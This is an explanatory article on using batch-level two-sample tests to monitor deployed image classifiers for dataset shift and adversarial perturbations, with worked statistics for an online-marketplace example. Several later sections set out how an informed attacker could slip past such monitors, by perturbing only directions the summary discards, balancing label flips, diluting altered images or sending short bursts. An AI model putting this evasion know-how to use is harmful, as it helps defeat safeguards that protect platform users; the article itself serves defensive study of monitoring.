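# Monitoring deployed image classifiers for dataset shift and adversarial perturbation with the same batch-level tests

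## How a batch-level test watches an image classifier

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns a label from a fixed list. Its developers measure its accuracy on labelled images before release. After release, few images are labelled because nobody checks thousands a day by hand, so a fall in accuracy can go unnoticed for a long time. Monitoring means looking for signs of trouble in the images or in the classifier's answers. One common method is a batch-level test, which compares a batch of recent images with a stored collection of trusted ones and raises an alarm when the two differ by more than chance would explain.

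An online marketplace might run a classifier that sorts sellers' photographs into ten categories, including weapons, which the site bans. One week, a phone maker releases a camera that renders colours warmer and smooths out texture, and the classifier's outputs drift. Another week, some sellers alter the pixels of their weapon photographs, too slightly for buyers to see, so that the classifier labels them as toys. In both weeks, the recent photographs differ from the trusted ones, so the same test can raise the same alarm. The site cannot tell the cause from the number that triggered it.

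### Dataset shift and adversarial examples

Let X be an image and Y its correct label. Dataset shift is any difference between the joint distribution of X and Y in the reference data and in deployment. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) classifies shifts in the usual way, by which part of the distribution changes.

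In a covariate shift, the distribution of images, P(X), changes, but the relation between image and correct label, P(Y | X), does not. The new phone camera causes this kind of shift. In hospitals, the usual causes are new scanners, new acquisition protocols and a different mix of patients, according to *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2024). In a prevalence shift, also called label shift, P(Y) changes while the images within each class, P(X | Y), look as before. For example, flu cases rise and fall with the seasons, and the marketplace gets more toys in December. In concept drift, P(Y | X) changes while the images stay the same. For example, if the marketplace decides that replica guns now count as weapons, the correct label for a photograph of one changes.

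A test that has only images or outputs cannot detect concept drift in this pure form. Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2023), in *One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift*, a survey of drift detection in data streams, make the general point that without labels, only a change in the distribution of the data itself can be detected. The test can detect a prevalence shift indirectly, because the distribution of images is a weighted mix of the classes, P(X) = Σ P(X | y) P(y), and new weights change the mix. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) gives this as the reason an image-based test reacts when an experimenter withholds images of one class.

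Detecting a shift does not show whether the classifier still works. Dolin and colleagues therefore separate the hypothesis that the distribution has not changed from the hypothesis that accuracy has not fallen by more than a margin τ. The operator chooses τ in advance, and testing the second hypothesis requires labelled images. A shift is harmful if it lowers accuracy by more than τ, whatever its cause, and benign if accuracy stays within that margin and no attacker caused the shift.

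Benign shifts can appear unexpectedly. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) ran their tests on the official training and test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits supposedly split at random, and detected a shift. The sixes in the training images lean slightly to the right, while those in the test images are more open and centred. A separate accuracy check classed the difference as harmless.

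An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered, usually slightly, so that the classifier gets it wrong. *Parseval Networks* (2017) adds the usual condition that a person could hardly tell the altered image from the original. The mathematical version replaces the person with a bound. Starting from an image x, the attacker looks for a perturbation ζ that makes the classifier's loss on x + ζ (its penalty for a wrong answer) as large as possible, subject to

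‖ζ‖ ≤ ε

where ε is the perturbation budget. Under the maximum norm, which takes the largest change in any single pixel value, ε = 4/255 means that no colour value on the ordinary scale from 0 to 255 moves by more than 4 steps. Other norms ration the change differently. The ℓ2 norm, for instance, limits the root of the summed squares, so an attacker can spend more on a few pixels and less on the rest.

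*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method, the well-known attack that needs the least computation. It finds whether raising or lowering each pixel value increases the loss J, then moves every value by ε in that direction at once. The perturbation is ζ = ε · sign(∇J), where the gradient is taken with respect to the image. Most newer attacks take many small steps instead of one large one. One network misclassified 89.4% of the images made with the fast gradient sign method, with an average confidence of 97.6%, so an operator cannot simply watch for low-confidence answers.

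By the definitions above, a set of adversarial examples is a covariate shift, because the images have changed but their correct labels have not. A test meant to detect shifts caused by new cameras can therefore react to attacks too. Adversarial examples may make up only part of a batch, and their share of its images is called the adversarial fraction, η. An informed attacker is one who knows the monitor and takes it into account.

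### From stored images to an alarm

The monitor starts from a reference set, a stored collection of trusted images. A network tends to be more confident on images it was trained on, so the reference images should come from held-out data, as in the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues. They should also resemble the images seen in normal use. Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) list this among the conditions their method, *USAD*, relies on; it uses batch tests specifically to detect attacks. Reference sets need not be huge. Roschewitz and colleagues used 2,000 chest X-rays in one set of experiments and 1,000 retinal photographs in another.

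New images then accumulate until there are enough to fill a window, the batch that is tested together. Windows can follow one another without overlap, or a window of constant size can slide along the stream, dropping its oldest image whenever a new one arrives. The reference set often stays the same until the operator replaces it. A window that spans the arrival of the new camera contains both old and new photographs, so it differs less from the reference set than a window of only new photographs would.

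Choosing the window size means trading statistical power against delay. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, tried ready-made monitoring libraries on aerial photographs with windows of 16, 32 and 64 images. Larger windows generally caught more of the shifts. They also take longer to fill, and the test itself can take longer to run, so on a fast drone the warning may come too late to be useful. The same statistical test also ran faster in one library than in another.

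Before any comparison, the monitor usually reduces each image to a short list of numbers, which can be done in several ways. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 3,072 values, and kernel-based comparisons, such as the MMD test below, lose much of their statistical power as the number of dimensions grows.

Principal component analysis finds the directions along which the images vary most and describes each image by its position along the first few. Rabanser and colleagues kept 32 components, which retained roughly 80% of the variance in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs. An autoencoder consists of an encoder network φ, which compresses an image into a few numbers, and a decoder network ψ, which rebuilds the image from them. Training makes the rebuilding error ‖x − ψ(φ(x))‖² small, and the monitor then uses only φ(x). *MLHOps* (2023), which covers machine learning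 in health care, cites work that compressed chest X-rays with a variant of the autoencoder before testing them.

The classifier can also reduce each image to a shorter list of numbers. Its last layer, the softmax, produces one nonnegative number per class, and these numbers add up to 1. Black-box shift detection (BBSD) tests these outputs, which takes almost no extra computation because the classifier produces them anyway. Zhou and colleagues test the penultimate layer, a longer list of features from which the network computes its answer. Roschewitz and colleagues preferred features from a separate network that had learned from images without labels, and projected them onto 32 principal components. They argue that a network trained to find pneumonia keeps what is useful for that task and may discard the traces of a different scanner. Their results mostly agree with this. Softmax outputs responded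 best to changes in prevalence, and features from the separate network did better on changes of scanner.

Every reduction discards information. Many different images end up with the same short list, so a change can in principle affect only the information that is lost. Rabanser and colleagues guessed that this would rarely happen by accident, but an attacker can look for such changes on purpose. The researchers stated explicitly that they did not offer their approach as a defence against worst-case attacks.

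The monitor now has two collections of short lists, one from the reference set and one from the window. It compares them with a two-sample test, which checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. The test reduces their difference to a single number, the test statistic T, and compares T with a threshold t. If T exceeds t, the monitor rejects the null hypothesis, that nothing has changed, and raises the alarm.

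Two batches from the same source never match exactly, so the threshold t must be above ordinary sampling noise. The false-alarm rate is the probability that the test raises an alarm when nothing has changed. The operator sets the maximum permitted rate, α, often at 0.05. Power is the probability of an alarm when the distribution has changed. Many tests report a p-value instead of T, which is the probability, if nothing has changed, of a statistic at least as large as the one observed. Raising an alarm whenever the p-value is at most α keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α.

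The operator can set α in advance but not power, which depends on how big the change turns out to be. Hinder and colleagues illustrate this with two normal distributions. As their means get closer, the amount of data needed to tell them apart grows without limit, so for any window size some changes are too small to detect. They conclude that monitoring should put controlling false alarms first, even though it will then miss mild shifts. The level α applies to only one window, so an operator who tests every hour has to allow for the repeated tests.

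### Four tests and their formulas

Most of this monitoring uses four tests: the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, the chi-squared test, the domain classifier and maximum mean discrepancy. *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model* (2026) lists the first three among representative methods for medical images. Maximum mean discrepancy is the usual choice in work on detecting attacks.

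**The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test** compares one number at a time. For any value z, let F_ref(z) be the share of reference images whose number is z or less, and F_new(z) the same share in the window. The statistic is the largest gap between these two cumulative distributions:

D = max over z of |F_ref(z) − F_new(z)|

The test needs no assumption about the shape of the distributions, and it responds to changes in spread as well as in level. But an image reduced to K numbers needs K tests, and each can raise a false alarm. Ten independent tests at 0.05 would produce at least one false alarm in about 40% of unchanged windows. The Bonferroni correction therefore raises an alarm only if the smallest of the K p-values falls below α/K. The probability of at least one false alarm is then no more than the sum of the K individual probabilities, which is at most K × α/K = α. This limit holds even when the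 numbers depend on one another, as softmax outputs do because they sum to 1.

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so with this correction, a test on raw pixels at α = 0.05 detects a shift only if at least one pixel has a p-value below about 0.00006. The p-value for the difference between the two sets of sixes was 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, well below this threshold.

For the marketplace, with ten softmax outputs and α = 0.05, each output gets its own test at 0.005. The standard large-sample rule, as printed in an appendix to *A connective differentiation of textual production in interaction networks* (2014), rejects the null hypothesis if

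D > c(α) · √((n + m) / (n · m))

where n and m are the numbers of images on the two sides and c(0.005) = 1.73. With 100 images on each side the critical gap is 1.73 × √(200 / 10,000), or about 0.245. With 1,000 on each side it is 1.73 × √(2,000 / 1,000,000), or about 0.077. Ten times the images shrink the gap by a factor of √10, a little over three.

Suppose the output for "toys" is 0.1 or less for 70 of 100 reference photographs but for only 44 of 100 photographs in the window. The gap at that point is 0.26, which is large enough to raise the alarm. The new phone's warm, smooth pictures might have raised the "toys" output for 26 ordinary objects, or someone might have altered 26 photographs of weapons to pass as toys. D would be 0.26 in both cases. A gap of 0.15 would not have raised the alarm with 100 photographs in each set, but would have raised it easily with 1,000 in each.

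Enlarging the reference set is an easy way to improve the test, but only up to a point. Comparing a window of 100 images with 10,000 reference images lowers the critical gap from 0.245 to 0.174, but no reference set can bring it below 0.173. Lowering it further requires a larger window.

**The chi-squared test** applies when the monitor keeps just the winning class for each image. It sets up a table with two rows, reference and window, and one column for each of the C classes. Each cell holds an observed count O. If both rows had the same class proportions, the expected count E in a cell would be its row total times its column total, divided by the number of images in the whole table. The statistic adds up the discrepancies over all cells,

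X² = Σ (O − E)² / E

and the monitor compares it with a chi-squared distribution with C − 1 degrees of freedom.

This hypothetical example merges the marketplace's other nine classes into one to keep the arithmetic short. The classifier labels 100 of 1,000 reference photographs as toys, and 150 of 1,000 in the window. The expected counts are 125 toys and 875 other items in each sample, which gives X² = 11.4, far above the critical value of 3.84 for one degree of freedom at α = 0.05. With the same percentages but only 100 photographs in each sample, X² is 1.14, which is too low to raise an alarm.

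This is the easiest of the four tests to explain to a manager, but it discards the most information. It does not flag a window in which the classifier's confidence has dropped sharply if the proportions of predicted labels stay the same.

**Maximum mean discrepancy**, or MMD, compares the whole list of numbers at once. It relies on a kernel, a function κ that scores the similarity of two images. Rabanser and colleagues use κ(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical lists and falls towards 0 as they move apart, and they set σ to the median distance between the points in the combined data. With x and x′ for two different reference images and y and y′ for two different window images,

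MMD² = average κ(x, x′) + average κ(y, y′) − 2 × average κ(x, y)

If both sets come from one source, a reference image is on average as similar to a window image as it is to another reference image. The terms then cancel except for sampling noise, which can make the estimate slightly negative. If the sources differ, images resemble their own set more than the other set, and the estimate is positive. With unlimited data and the kernels in common use, MMD is zero only when the distributions are identical. In small windows, however, Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD responds mainly to a shift in the average and poorly to a change in spread.

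Computing it means comparing every image with every other, so the work grows with the square of the number of images. For that reason, Rabanser and colleagues used windows of at most 1,000 images.

No printed table gives the threshold for MMD, because the distribution of the statistic depends on the data. A permutation test gets the threshold from the images themselves:

1. Compute the statistic T for the real split into reference set and window.
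2. Pool all the images, shuffle them, and deal them out again into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the statistic for the shuffled groups, and repeat the shuffle R times in all.
4. Count the number b of shuffled values that are at least as large as T, and set p = (1 + b) / (R + 1).
5. Raise the alarm if p ≤ α.

If nothing has changed, the labels "reference" and "window" are arbitrary, so the real split is just another random split and lands in the top 5% no more than 5% of the time. With R = 199 shuffles and α = 0.05, the alarm goes off if at most nine shuffled values reach T. With fewer than 19 shuffles, it can never go off because p cannot get down to 0.05.

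The procedure also works for other statistics, and it keeps the false-alarm rate at or below α even for small windows. However, it requires images that are interchangeable under the null hypothesis. Roschewitz and colleagues worked with mammograms, which come as four images per examination, so they shuffled whole examinations. Shuffling the images individually would have pushed the false-alarm rate above α. Consecutive frames from a fixed camera would need similar care.

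**The domain classifier** is a second classifier, trained to tell reference images from window images. The monitor splits both sets in half, trains on the first halves and counts how many images in the held-out halves the domain classifier assigns to the correct set. If nothing has changed, there is nothing to learn and it does no better than a coin. *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023) traces the idea to a 2004 proposal by Friedman. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) sets out the statistics: with N held-out images, half from each side,

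number correct ~ Binomial(N, 1/2)

when the two distributions are the same. With N = 100, a coin gets 59 or more right about 4.4% of the time, so 59 correct answers are enough for an alarm at α = 0.05. With N = 1,000, an accuracy of about 53% will do. This counts only results better than chance. Rabanser and colleagues test for a deviation in either direction, which raises the bar slightly.

The method can detect differences that no one specified in advance. But it uses half the images for training, which weakens it when the window is small, and it needs a new classifier for every window. Roschewitz and colleagues left it out of their comparison for that reason.

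### One verdict for the whole window

Each of the four tests returns a single answer about a whole batch of images. *Statistical hypothesis testing versus machine-learning binary classification* (2020) distinguishes hypothesis tests, which make one decision from a whole sample, from classifiers, which make one for every instance. A detector that judges images one by one is a classifier in this sense. It gives each image a score, such as the largest softmax output or the distance of the image's features from those of the training images, and flags the image if the score crosses a threshold.

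A batch-level test and a check on single images can disagree without either being wrong. If toys make up half the window where they used to make up a tenth, the distribution has changed, even though each photograph is ordinary. A camera that makes every image 2% darker has a similar effect, since the average moves while each image stays well within the usual range. Conversely, one altered photograph among a thousand hardly moves any of the four statistics, so the window passes the test with the altered photograph in it.

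Neither an alarm nor its absence therefore shows whether a particular image is adversarial or out of distribution. α limits the share of unchanged windows that set off an alarm. It is not an error rate for single images, and it does not indicate how many images in a suspicious window are adversarial. Rabanser and colleagues note that their own framework cannot decide whether a given sample is in or out of distribution.

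A detector that scores single images doesn't have to wait for a full window. Almansour and Tonguz measured six such scores on their aerial photographs, and most took less than a millisecond per image, though they separated shifted images from familiar ones only moderately well. Individual adversarial examples are even harder to detect. Zhou and colleagues, citing earlier work, describe detecting them as nearly as hard as building a classifier that resists them. They present the batch test as a deliberate choice to give up some detail about single images so that the operator can control the false-alarm rate.

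A batch test can still give some information about single images. A domain classifier ranks the window's images by how confidently it assigns them to the window. Rabanser and colleagues used the top of that ranking to show a person what had changed, which is how they found the leaning sixes. Zhou and colleagues split their statistics into one contribution per image, so that an operator can start with the images that contributed most to the alarm. Both rankings help in deciding where to look first, but neither comes with an error rate for the individual image.

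## What theory says about one test for two causes

A two-sample test has a single null hypothesis, that the reference set and the window come from the same distribution. This hypothesis is false if the two distributions differ for any reason. Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) tested it to look for attacks in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*. Rabanser and colleagues tested it to look for added noise, missing classes and images altered with the fast gradient sign method. None of the four tests' formulas has a term for where the images came from.

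The case for treating the two causes together follows from a line of algebra. Let P be the distribution of clean images, which the reference set represents, and A the distribution of adversarial examples. If a fraction η of the window is adversarial, the window's distribution is

Q = (1 − η)P + ηA, so that Q − P = η(A − P)

If A differs from P and η is above zero, then Q differs from P and the null hypothesis is false. The algebra is the same when A stands for photographs from the new phone and η for that phone's share of uploads. A proof that a test keeps its false-alarm rate below α, or that its power approaches 1 as both samples grow, therefore applies to both causes.

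Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, proved a similar result for classification itself. Their algorithm receives labelled training examples from P and a batch of unlabelled test examples from any source, including an adversary who knows the whole system and has unlimited computing power. It returns a classifier that may decline to answer, but that makes few errors on the test examples and declines few examples from P. The guarantee applies to sets of classification rules with bounded VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can label in every possible combination. Deep networks are so flexible that such bounds are rarely useful to an operator, but the proof shows that one guarantee can cover both natural and hostile changes.

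### Whether adversarial examples must differ from clean images

The algebra assumes that A and P differ, and Grosse and colleagues argued that they must. Each class has a real distribution of images, and a classifier trained on a finite sample learns only an approximation of it. The attacker looks for images that belong to the class but do not fit what the classifier learned. The adversarial examples of a class form their own distribution. If it matched the learned one, the classifier would label the examples correctly, and by definition it doesn't. So the two differ, and a consistent test (one whose power approaches 1 as the sample grows) will detect the difference given enough examples. In their experiments, 50 adversarial examples were often enough.

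A classifier's error on an image does not show that the image came from a different distribution. Suppose the classifier gets 5% of clean photographs wrong. Those photographs came from the same sellers and cameras as the ones it gets right.

The argument does work for a whole batch. If the classifier is wrong on 5% of images from P and on nearly all images from A, the two distributions give very different probabilities to the set of images it gets wrong, so they cannot be equal. But the same reasoning applies to 50 ordinary errors picked out by hand. A seller who photographs a knife a hundred times and uploads only the shots that the classifier misses has shifted the distribution without altering any image. The argument therefore shows that someone or something has selected for errors, but not that a perturbation leaves a statistical trace of its own.

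Another problem is that Grosse and colleagues' contradiction concerns the distribution that the classifier learned, while an operator's reference set is a sample from the real distribution. They accept that adversarial examples are consistent with the real distribution of the class. The error-rate version of the argument avoids this problem if each image has only one correct label. Whether the classifier is wrong on an image then depends only on the image, so errors can become more common only if the distribution of images changes.

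The monitor has no labels, so it cannot measure this property. It has to detect the difference some other way, and theory does not guarantee that it can. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) studies a game that closely resembles batch monitoring. A defender trains a classifier and shows it to an attacker, who sends back a batch of inputs. The defender then accepts or flags the whole batch. A defence succeeds if it accepts clean batches and, against every attacker with a given amount of computing power, either flags the batch or keeps the error rate on it low.

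For some learning tasks, no such defence exists. Głuch and colleagues built one of these tasks with fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computing on data without decrypting them. The attacker, using fewer resources than the defender, can produce inputs that cause many errors and that no defender within the resource limits can tell from clean data. The distributions differ, as Grosse and colleagues would predict, but finding the difference would take too much computation. Głuch and colleagues also proved that for tasks of bounded VC dimension, a defence exists against every attacker, however powerful.

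The encrypted task is artificial and weak evidence about photographs of toys and weapons, but it does refute the general claim that a statistical test must be able to detect adversarial examples. Whether a practical test detects them depends on the task, the attacker and the test. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that later attacks, which took more computation, defeated their approach.

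### An alarm without a cause

When the test correctly rejects equality, the operator learns only that P ≠ Q, which is true of many possible Qs. Zhou and colleagues designed their method to detect attacks, but they write that it tests for equality "rather than adversariality" and may also flag benign shifts that alter the same properties of the features. Their theorem limits the probability of calling a clean window adversarial to α, but only when the clean images come from the same distribution as the reference set. It therefore does not cover a window of unperturbed photographs from the new phone.

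α also doesn't indicate how likely an alarm is to mean an attack. Suppose the marketplace tests 1,000 windows in a year, of which 940 are unchanged, 50 contain a natural shift and 10 contain an attack. With α = 0.05 and a power of 0.9 against both kinds of change, the expected counts are 47 false alarms, 45 alarms from natural shifts and 9 from attacks, so about 9% of the alarms are attacks. With 10 natural shifts and 50 attacks instead, the figure would be about 45%, though the test, threshold and expected number of alarms would be the same. The operator therefore needs information beyond the p-value to estimate how likely an alarm is to mean an attack.

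Zhou and colleagues suggest testing whether the distance between P and Q exceeds an acceptable amount, instead of whether it is zero. This more tolerant null hypothesis would prevent alarms for small natural changes. But the test would still distinguish changes only by size, so it would flag a large natural change and miss a small attack.

Natural and adversarial changes do differ in how they arise. In *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, a study that uses cybersecurity data, Sethi and Kantardzic (2018) list three characteristics of adversarial drift: it affects only the malicious class, it depends on the deployed classifier, and it is meant to make that classifier fail. The attacker usually starts by probing the classifier and observing its responses. Sethi and Kantardzic point out that most drift detectors assume drift is independent of the classifier.

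The most important difference between the two causes here is how they depend on the classifier. The new phone would have produced the same warm, smooth pictures whichever network the marketplace had installed. The altered weapon photographs would probably have had different pixels if the marketplace had trained a different network, although adversarial examples often fool several networks at once. A two-sample test cannot detect this difference because it uses only the images that arrived, not those that would have arrived under another classifier. In principle, a natural process and an attacker could produce exactly the same Q.

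The rule has exceptions, because natural shift can also depend on the deployed classifier. If the classifier keeps blocking kitchen knives as weapons, honest sellers may start photographing the knives in their boxes, which changes the classifier's inputs without any attack.

A test that detected the last three camera changes will probably detect the next one, because phone makers do not design cameras to evade the marketplace's monitor. An attacker may choose A to evade it, after studying P, the classifier and perhaps the test statistic. The theorems show that power approaches 1 for a fixed A that differs from P in the relevant properties, but they give no lower bound on power when an attacker chooses A to reduce it.

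Sethi and Kantardzic describe an extreme case, taken from earlier work, in which an attacker knows enough about the training data to imitate legitimate samples perfectly. Malicious and legitimate inputs then overlap in every feature the system measures, so retraining on the same features does not help, and the defender needs to find new ones. Sethi and Kantardzic argue for designing systems to avoid this situation, even if this makes evasion slightly easier, because a defender can recover from an attack that leaves a detectable change.

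### Changes that leave the images or their summaries alone

A label-free test cannot detect some changes, however many images the operator collects. If a change affects only the information that the monitor discards when it reduces each image to a few numbers, the probability of an alarm stays at or below α.

Suppose the monitor keeps 32 principal components of an image with 3,072 values. The pixels can then change in 3,040 independent directions without changing any of the 32 numbers. An attacker who knows the components can restrict a perturbation to those directions by subtracting the part that lies along the components. The classifier still receives the full image, so the remaining perturbation may be enough to cause a misclassification.

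Testing the classifier's outputs makes an attack harder to hide, because an attack that changes the label must change the output. But the test compares distributions and does not track changes to individual images. If the monitor records only the predicted class of each image, an attacker who changes ten predictions from weapon to toy and ten from toy to weapon leaves every class count unchanged.

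A test can also miss a change because of the statistic it uses. The variance discrepancy, one of two statistics that Zhou and colleagues introduced, compares how widely the features of the two sets spread, so a window whose features have all moved to a new centre with the same spread would pass. Zhou and colleagues note that an operator can add MMD to cover such cases, but they also found that adding it lowered the power against weak attacks.

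The test cannot detect pure concept drift, such as the marketplace's new policy on replica guns, whatever reduction or statistic it uses. The images come from the same distribution as before, so the test raises an alarm exactly as often as before, even if the classifier is now wrong on every image.

Lafrance, Khoury and Tremblay (2026), in *Causal Parametric Drift Simulation*, make the same point about classifiers for tabular data, and add that monitors built on principal components or autoencoders track only P(X). Solving this problem requires labels or outside knowledge, such as a record of the policy change, rather than more data or better statistics. Adversarial examples are a covariate shift and do not belong to this category, but the absence of an alarm is still no evidence that the classifier is accurate.

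### What black-box shift detection assumes

BBSD, the test on classifier outputs, comes with a theorem that seems to do better, since it connects a change in the outputs to a particular cause. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, developed it for prevalence shift. They imagine a pneumonia classifier that finds the disease in about 0.1% of chest X-rays for several months and then, in January, in 5%. If the only thing that has changed is how many patients are ill, the hospital can work backwards from the classifier's answers to the real rate. The theorem has three assumptions:

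- The images within each class look as they did before, so q(x | y) = p(x | y), where p refers to the reference data and q to the new data.
- Every class in the new data also occurs in the reference data.
- The classifier's confusion matrix is invertible. This matrix, C, records how often the classifier gives each answer for images of each class. It is invertible if no class has a pattern of answers that one could obtain by mixing the patterns of the others.

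The classifier's answer ŷ depends only on the image. If the images within a class have not changed, the classifier therefore makes the same errors on that class at the same rates, and q(ŷ | y) = p(ŷ | y). Adding up over the classes gives

q(ŷ) = Σ p(ŷ | y) q(y)

We get the left side by counting answers in the window, and the rates p(ŷ | y) from labelled reference data. Because C is invertible, only one set of class proportions q(y) fits, so the class proportions have changed if and only if the distribution of answers has changed.

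A made-up version of the marketplace with two classes shows what an attack does to this. Weapons are 20% of the reference photographs. The classifier recognises 90% of them and wrongly calls 5% of the other photographs weapons, so it labels 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 22% of all photographs as weapons. Now sellers alter half of the weapon photographs, and the classifier misses every altered one. It recognises only 45% of the weapons, and the share that it labels as weapons falls to 0.45 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8 = 13%. The operator, still using the old rates, solves

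0.13 = 0.9w + 0.05(1 − w)

and gets w = 0.094. The method reports that weapons have dropped to about 9% of photographs, when they are still 20%. An operator who trusted it might relax.

The attack broke the assumption that the distribution of images within a class stays the same. Half of the weapon photographs are now altered, so q(x | weapon) no longer equals p(x | weapon), and the old error rates are out of date. Checking that the confusion matrix is invertible would not reveal this, because the attack does not change the matrix. *Graph-Smoothed Bayesian Black-Box Shift Estimator and Its Information Geometry* (2025) notes in restating the method that the matrix depends only on the source data.

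A test on the predicted labels can also miss both causes if their effects cancel out. Suppose weapons double to 40% of photographs while sellers alter about 47% of the weapon photographs, so that the classifier recognises only 47.5% of them. It then labels 0.475 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 = 22% of all photographs as weapons, the same as before. A test on the full softmax outputs might still detect a change if the altered photographs received unusual confidence values.

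The new phone breaks the same assumption because it changes how photographs of every class look. So an operator using the method can mistake a new camera or an attack for a change in prevalence. BBSD needs none of the three assumptions just to detect a shift, though. The classifier is fixed, so if the distribution of its outputs has changed, the distribution of images must have changed too. The limit on false alarms therefore still holds, and in the experiments of Rabanser and colleagues, BBSD worked well on many shifts that violated its assumptions. But without the assumptions, the operator can't diagnose the shift or conclude from an unchanged distribution of outputs that the distribution of images is unchanged.

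### How dilution weakens the test

An attacker can also escape detection by altering only a few of the images in a window. If P is the clean distribution, A the adversarial one, and η the fraction of altered images, the window's distribution Q satisfies Q − P = η(A − P). The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, so if that gap is Δ between purely clean and purely adversarial images, it shrinks to ηΔ when only a fraction η of the window is adversarial.

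The sampling noise does not shrink with it. The critical gap in the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test is c(α) · √((n + m) / (n · m)) for n reference images and m window images. It is convenient to define the effective sample size

N_eff = nm / (n + m)

so that the critical gap becomes c(α) / √N_eff. The adversarial gap reaches it when ηΔ ≥ c(α) / √N_eff, or equivalently when

N_eff ≥ c(α)² / (η²Δ²)

The required effective sample size therefore grows as 1/η². Halving the adversarial fraction quadruples it.

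Testing each of the marketplace's ten outputs at 0.005 gives c = 1.73. If Δ is 0.8, meaning that fully adversarial windows look very different from clean ones, then the gap at η = 10% is 0.08 and N_eff must be about 470. At η = 5%, N_eff must be about 1,870, which takes about 3,740 images on each side. Even these sample sizes give only a roughly even chance of an alarm, because they make the threshold equal to the true gap.

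The same rule holds for other tests. The squared MMD shrinks by a factor of η² and its noise shrinks as 1/N_eff, so the required N_eff is again proportional to 1/η². At η = 10%, even a domain classifier that recognises every adversarial image can classify at most 55% of held-out images correctly, and it needs around 270 of them for that accuracy to exceed the critical value. At η = 5%, the best possible accuracy is 52.5%, and it needs around 1,080 images.

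Zhou and colleagues derived a version for their own two statistics that also takes the risk of a missed attack into account. If β is the acceptable probability of missing the attack, then up to a constant it is enough that

N_eff · η² · Δ² ≥ log(1/α) + log(1/β)

where Δ measures the difference that the statistic picks up. If Δ is close to zero, no realistic sample size will do. Their formula for the variance discrepancy also implies an odd special case. Mixing two groups of features with different centres increases the overall spread, but if the adversarial features are more tightly packed than the clean ones, they reduce it. At some value of η the two effects may cancel, and the window then has the same spread as the reference set.

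Since 1/N_eff = 1/n + 1/m, the effective sample size is always below the smaller of n and m. Collecting more images on one side soon stops helping:

| Reference images (n) | Window images (m) | N_eff |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 33 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 100 | unlimited | 100 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 909 |

With 100 reference images, enlarging the window 20-fold raises N_eff only from 33 to 91, a factor of 2.7. The smallest detectable fraction falls by the square root of that factor, for instance from 10% to about 6%. Zhou and colleagues say this is why small adversarial fractions remained hard to detect even with large windows in their experiments, which used 100 reference images. For an operator worried about diluted attacks, enlarging the reference set is therefore the better first step.

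The calculation so far assumes that η stays the same as the window grows. This is reasonable for the new phone, whose share of uploads doesn't depend on how the operator divides the stream, but less so for an attacker who needs to get only a fixed number of images through. If K images are adversarial, η = K/m. With a very large reference set, N_eff is close to m, so N_eff · η² is about K²/m, which falls as m grows. To reach the threshold in the example above, K must be at least about 2.2 × √m, which is 22 altered photographs in a window of 100, 68 in a window of 1,000 and 216 in a window of 10,000. A longer window therefore makes a small, steady change easier to detect but a short burst harder to detect.

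### Tramèr's reduction and its limits

When only a few images are adversarial, checking each image separately can produce more false alarms than correct detections. In an example from Zhou and colleagues, 1% of 1,000 images are adversarial and the detector wrongly flags 5% of clean images, so it raises about 50 false alarms and catches at most 10 attacks. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gave a more fundamental reason for caution.

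Tramèr considers a classifier that can reject an image instead of labelling it. It is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it labels x correctly and, for every altered image within distance ε of x, either rejects the image or labels it correctly. Tramèr proved that anyone who has such a detector can build an ordinary classifier, with no option to reject, that is robust at distance ε/2. It works as follows on an image x̂ that an attacker has moved by at most ε/2:

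1. Run the detector on x̂. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all images within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector does not reject, and use the label of that image.

The search always succeeds because the detector accepts the original x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂. Any image x′ that the search finds is also within ε/2 of x̂, so it is at most ε from x. The detector's guarantee applies at that distance, so the label is correct. The same idea appears in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

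The search is far too slow to run on a real network, but the construction needs no additional training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power. A claim about detection at ε should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim about classification at ε/2.

Tramèr applied this standard to 14 published detectors and found that the claims for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any known at the time. One detector for CIFAR-10 supposedly achieved 75% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 distance of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier had 30%. The 12 include the work of Grosse and colleagues. Tramèr's result presumably concerns their classifier with an extra output class for adversarial images, since their statistical test does not judge single images.

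Despite this result, the claims could be true if the researchers had made a breakthrough in robust classification that no one had noticed. Tramèr thinks a simpler explanation is more likely. Most of the researchers had tested their detectors on a fixed set of attacks and concluded that the detectors would withstand all attacks. Other researchers later broke a number of these detectors.

The reduction does not apply directly to batch-level tests. It requires a detector that accepts or rejects each image, and a batch test does not judge images individually, so there is nothing for step 2 to search for. A batch test's guarantee is also weaker, because the test may let a few adversarial images through in every window and still work as intended.

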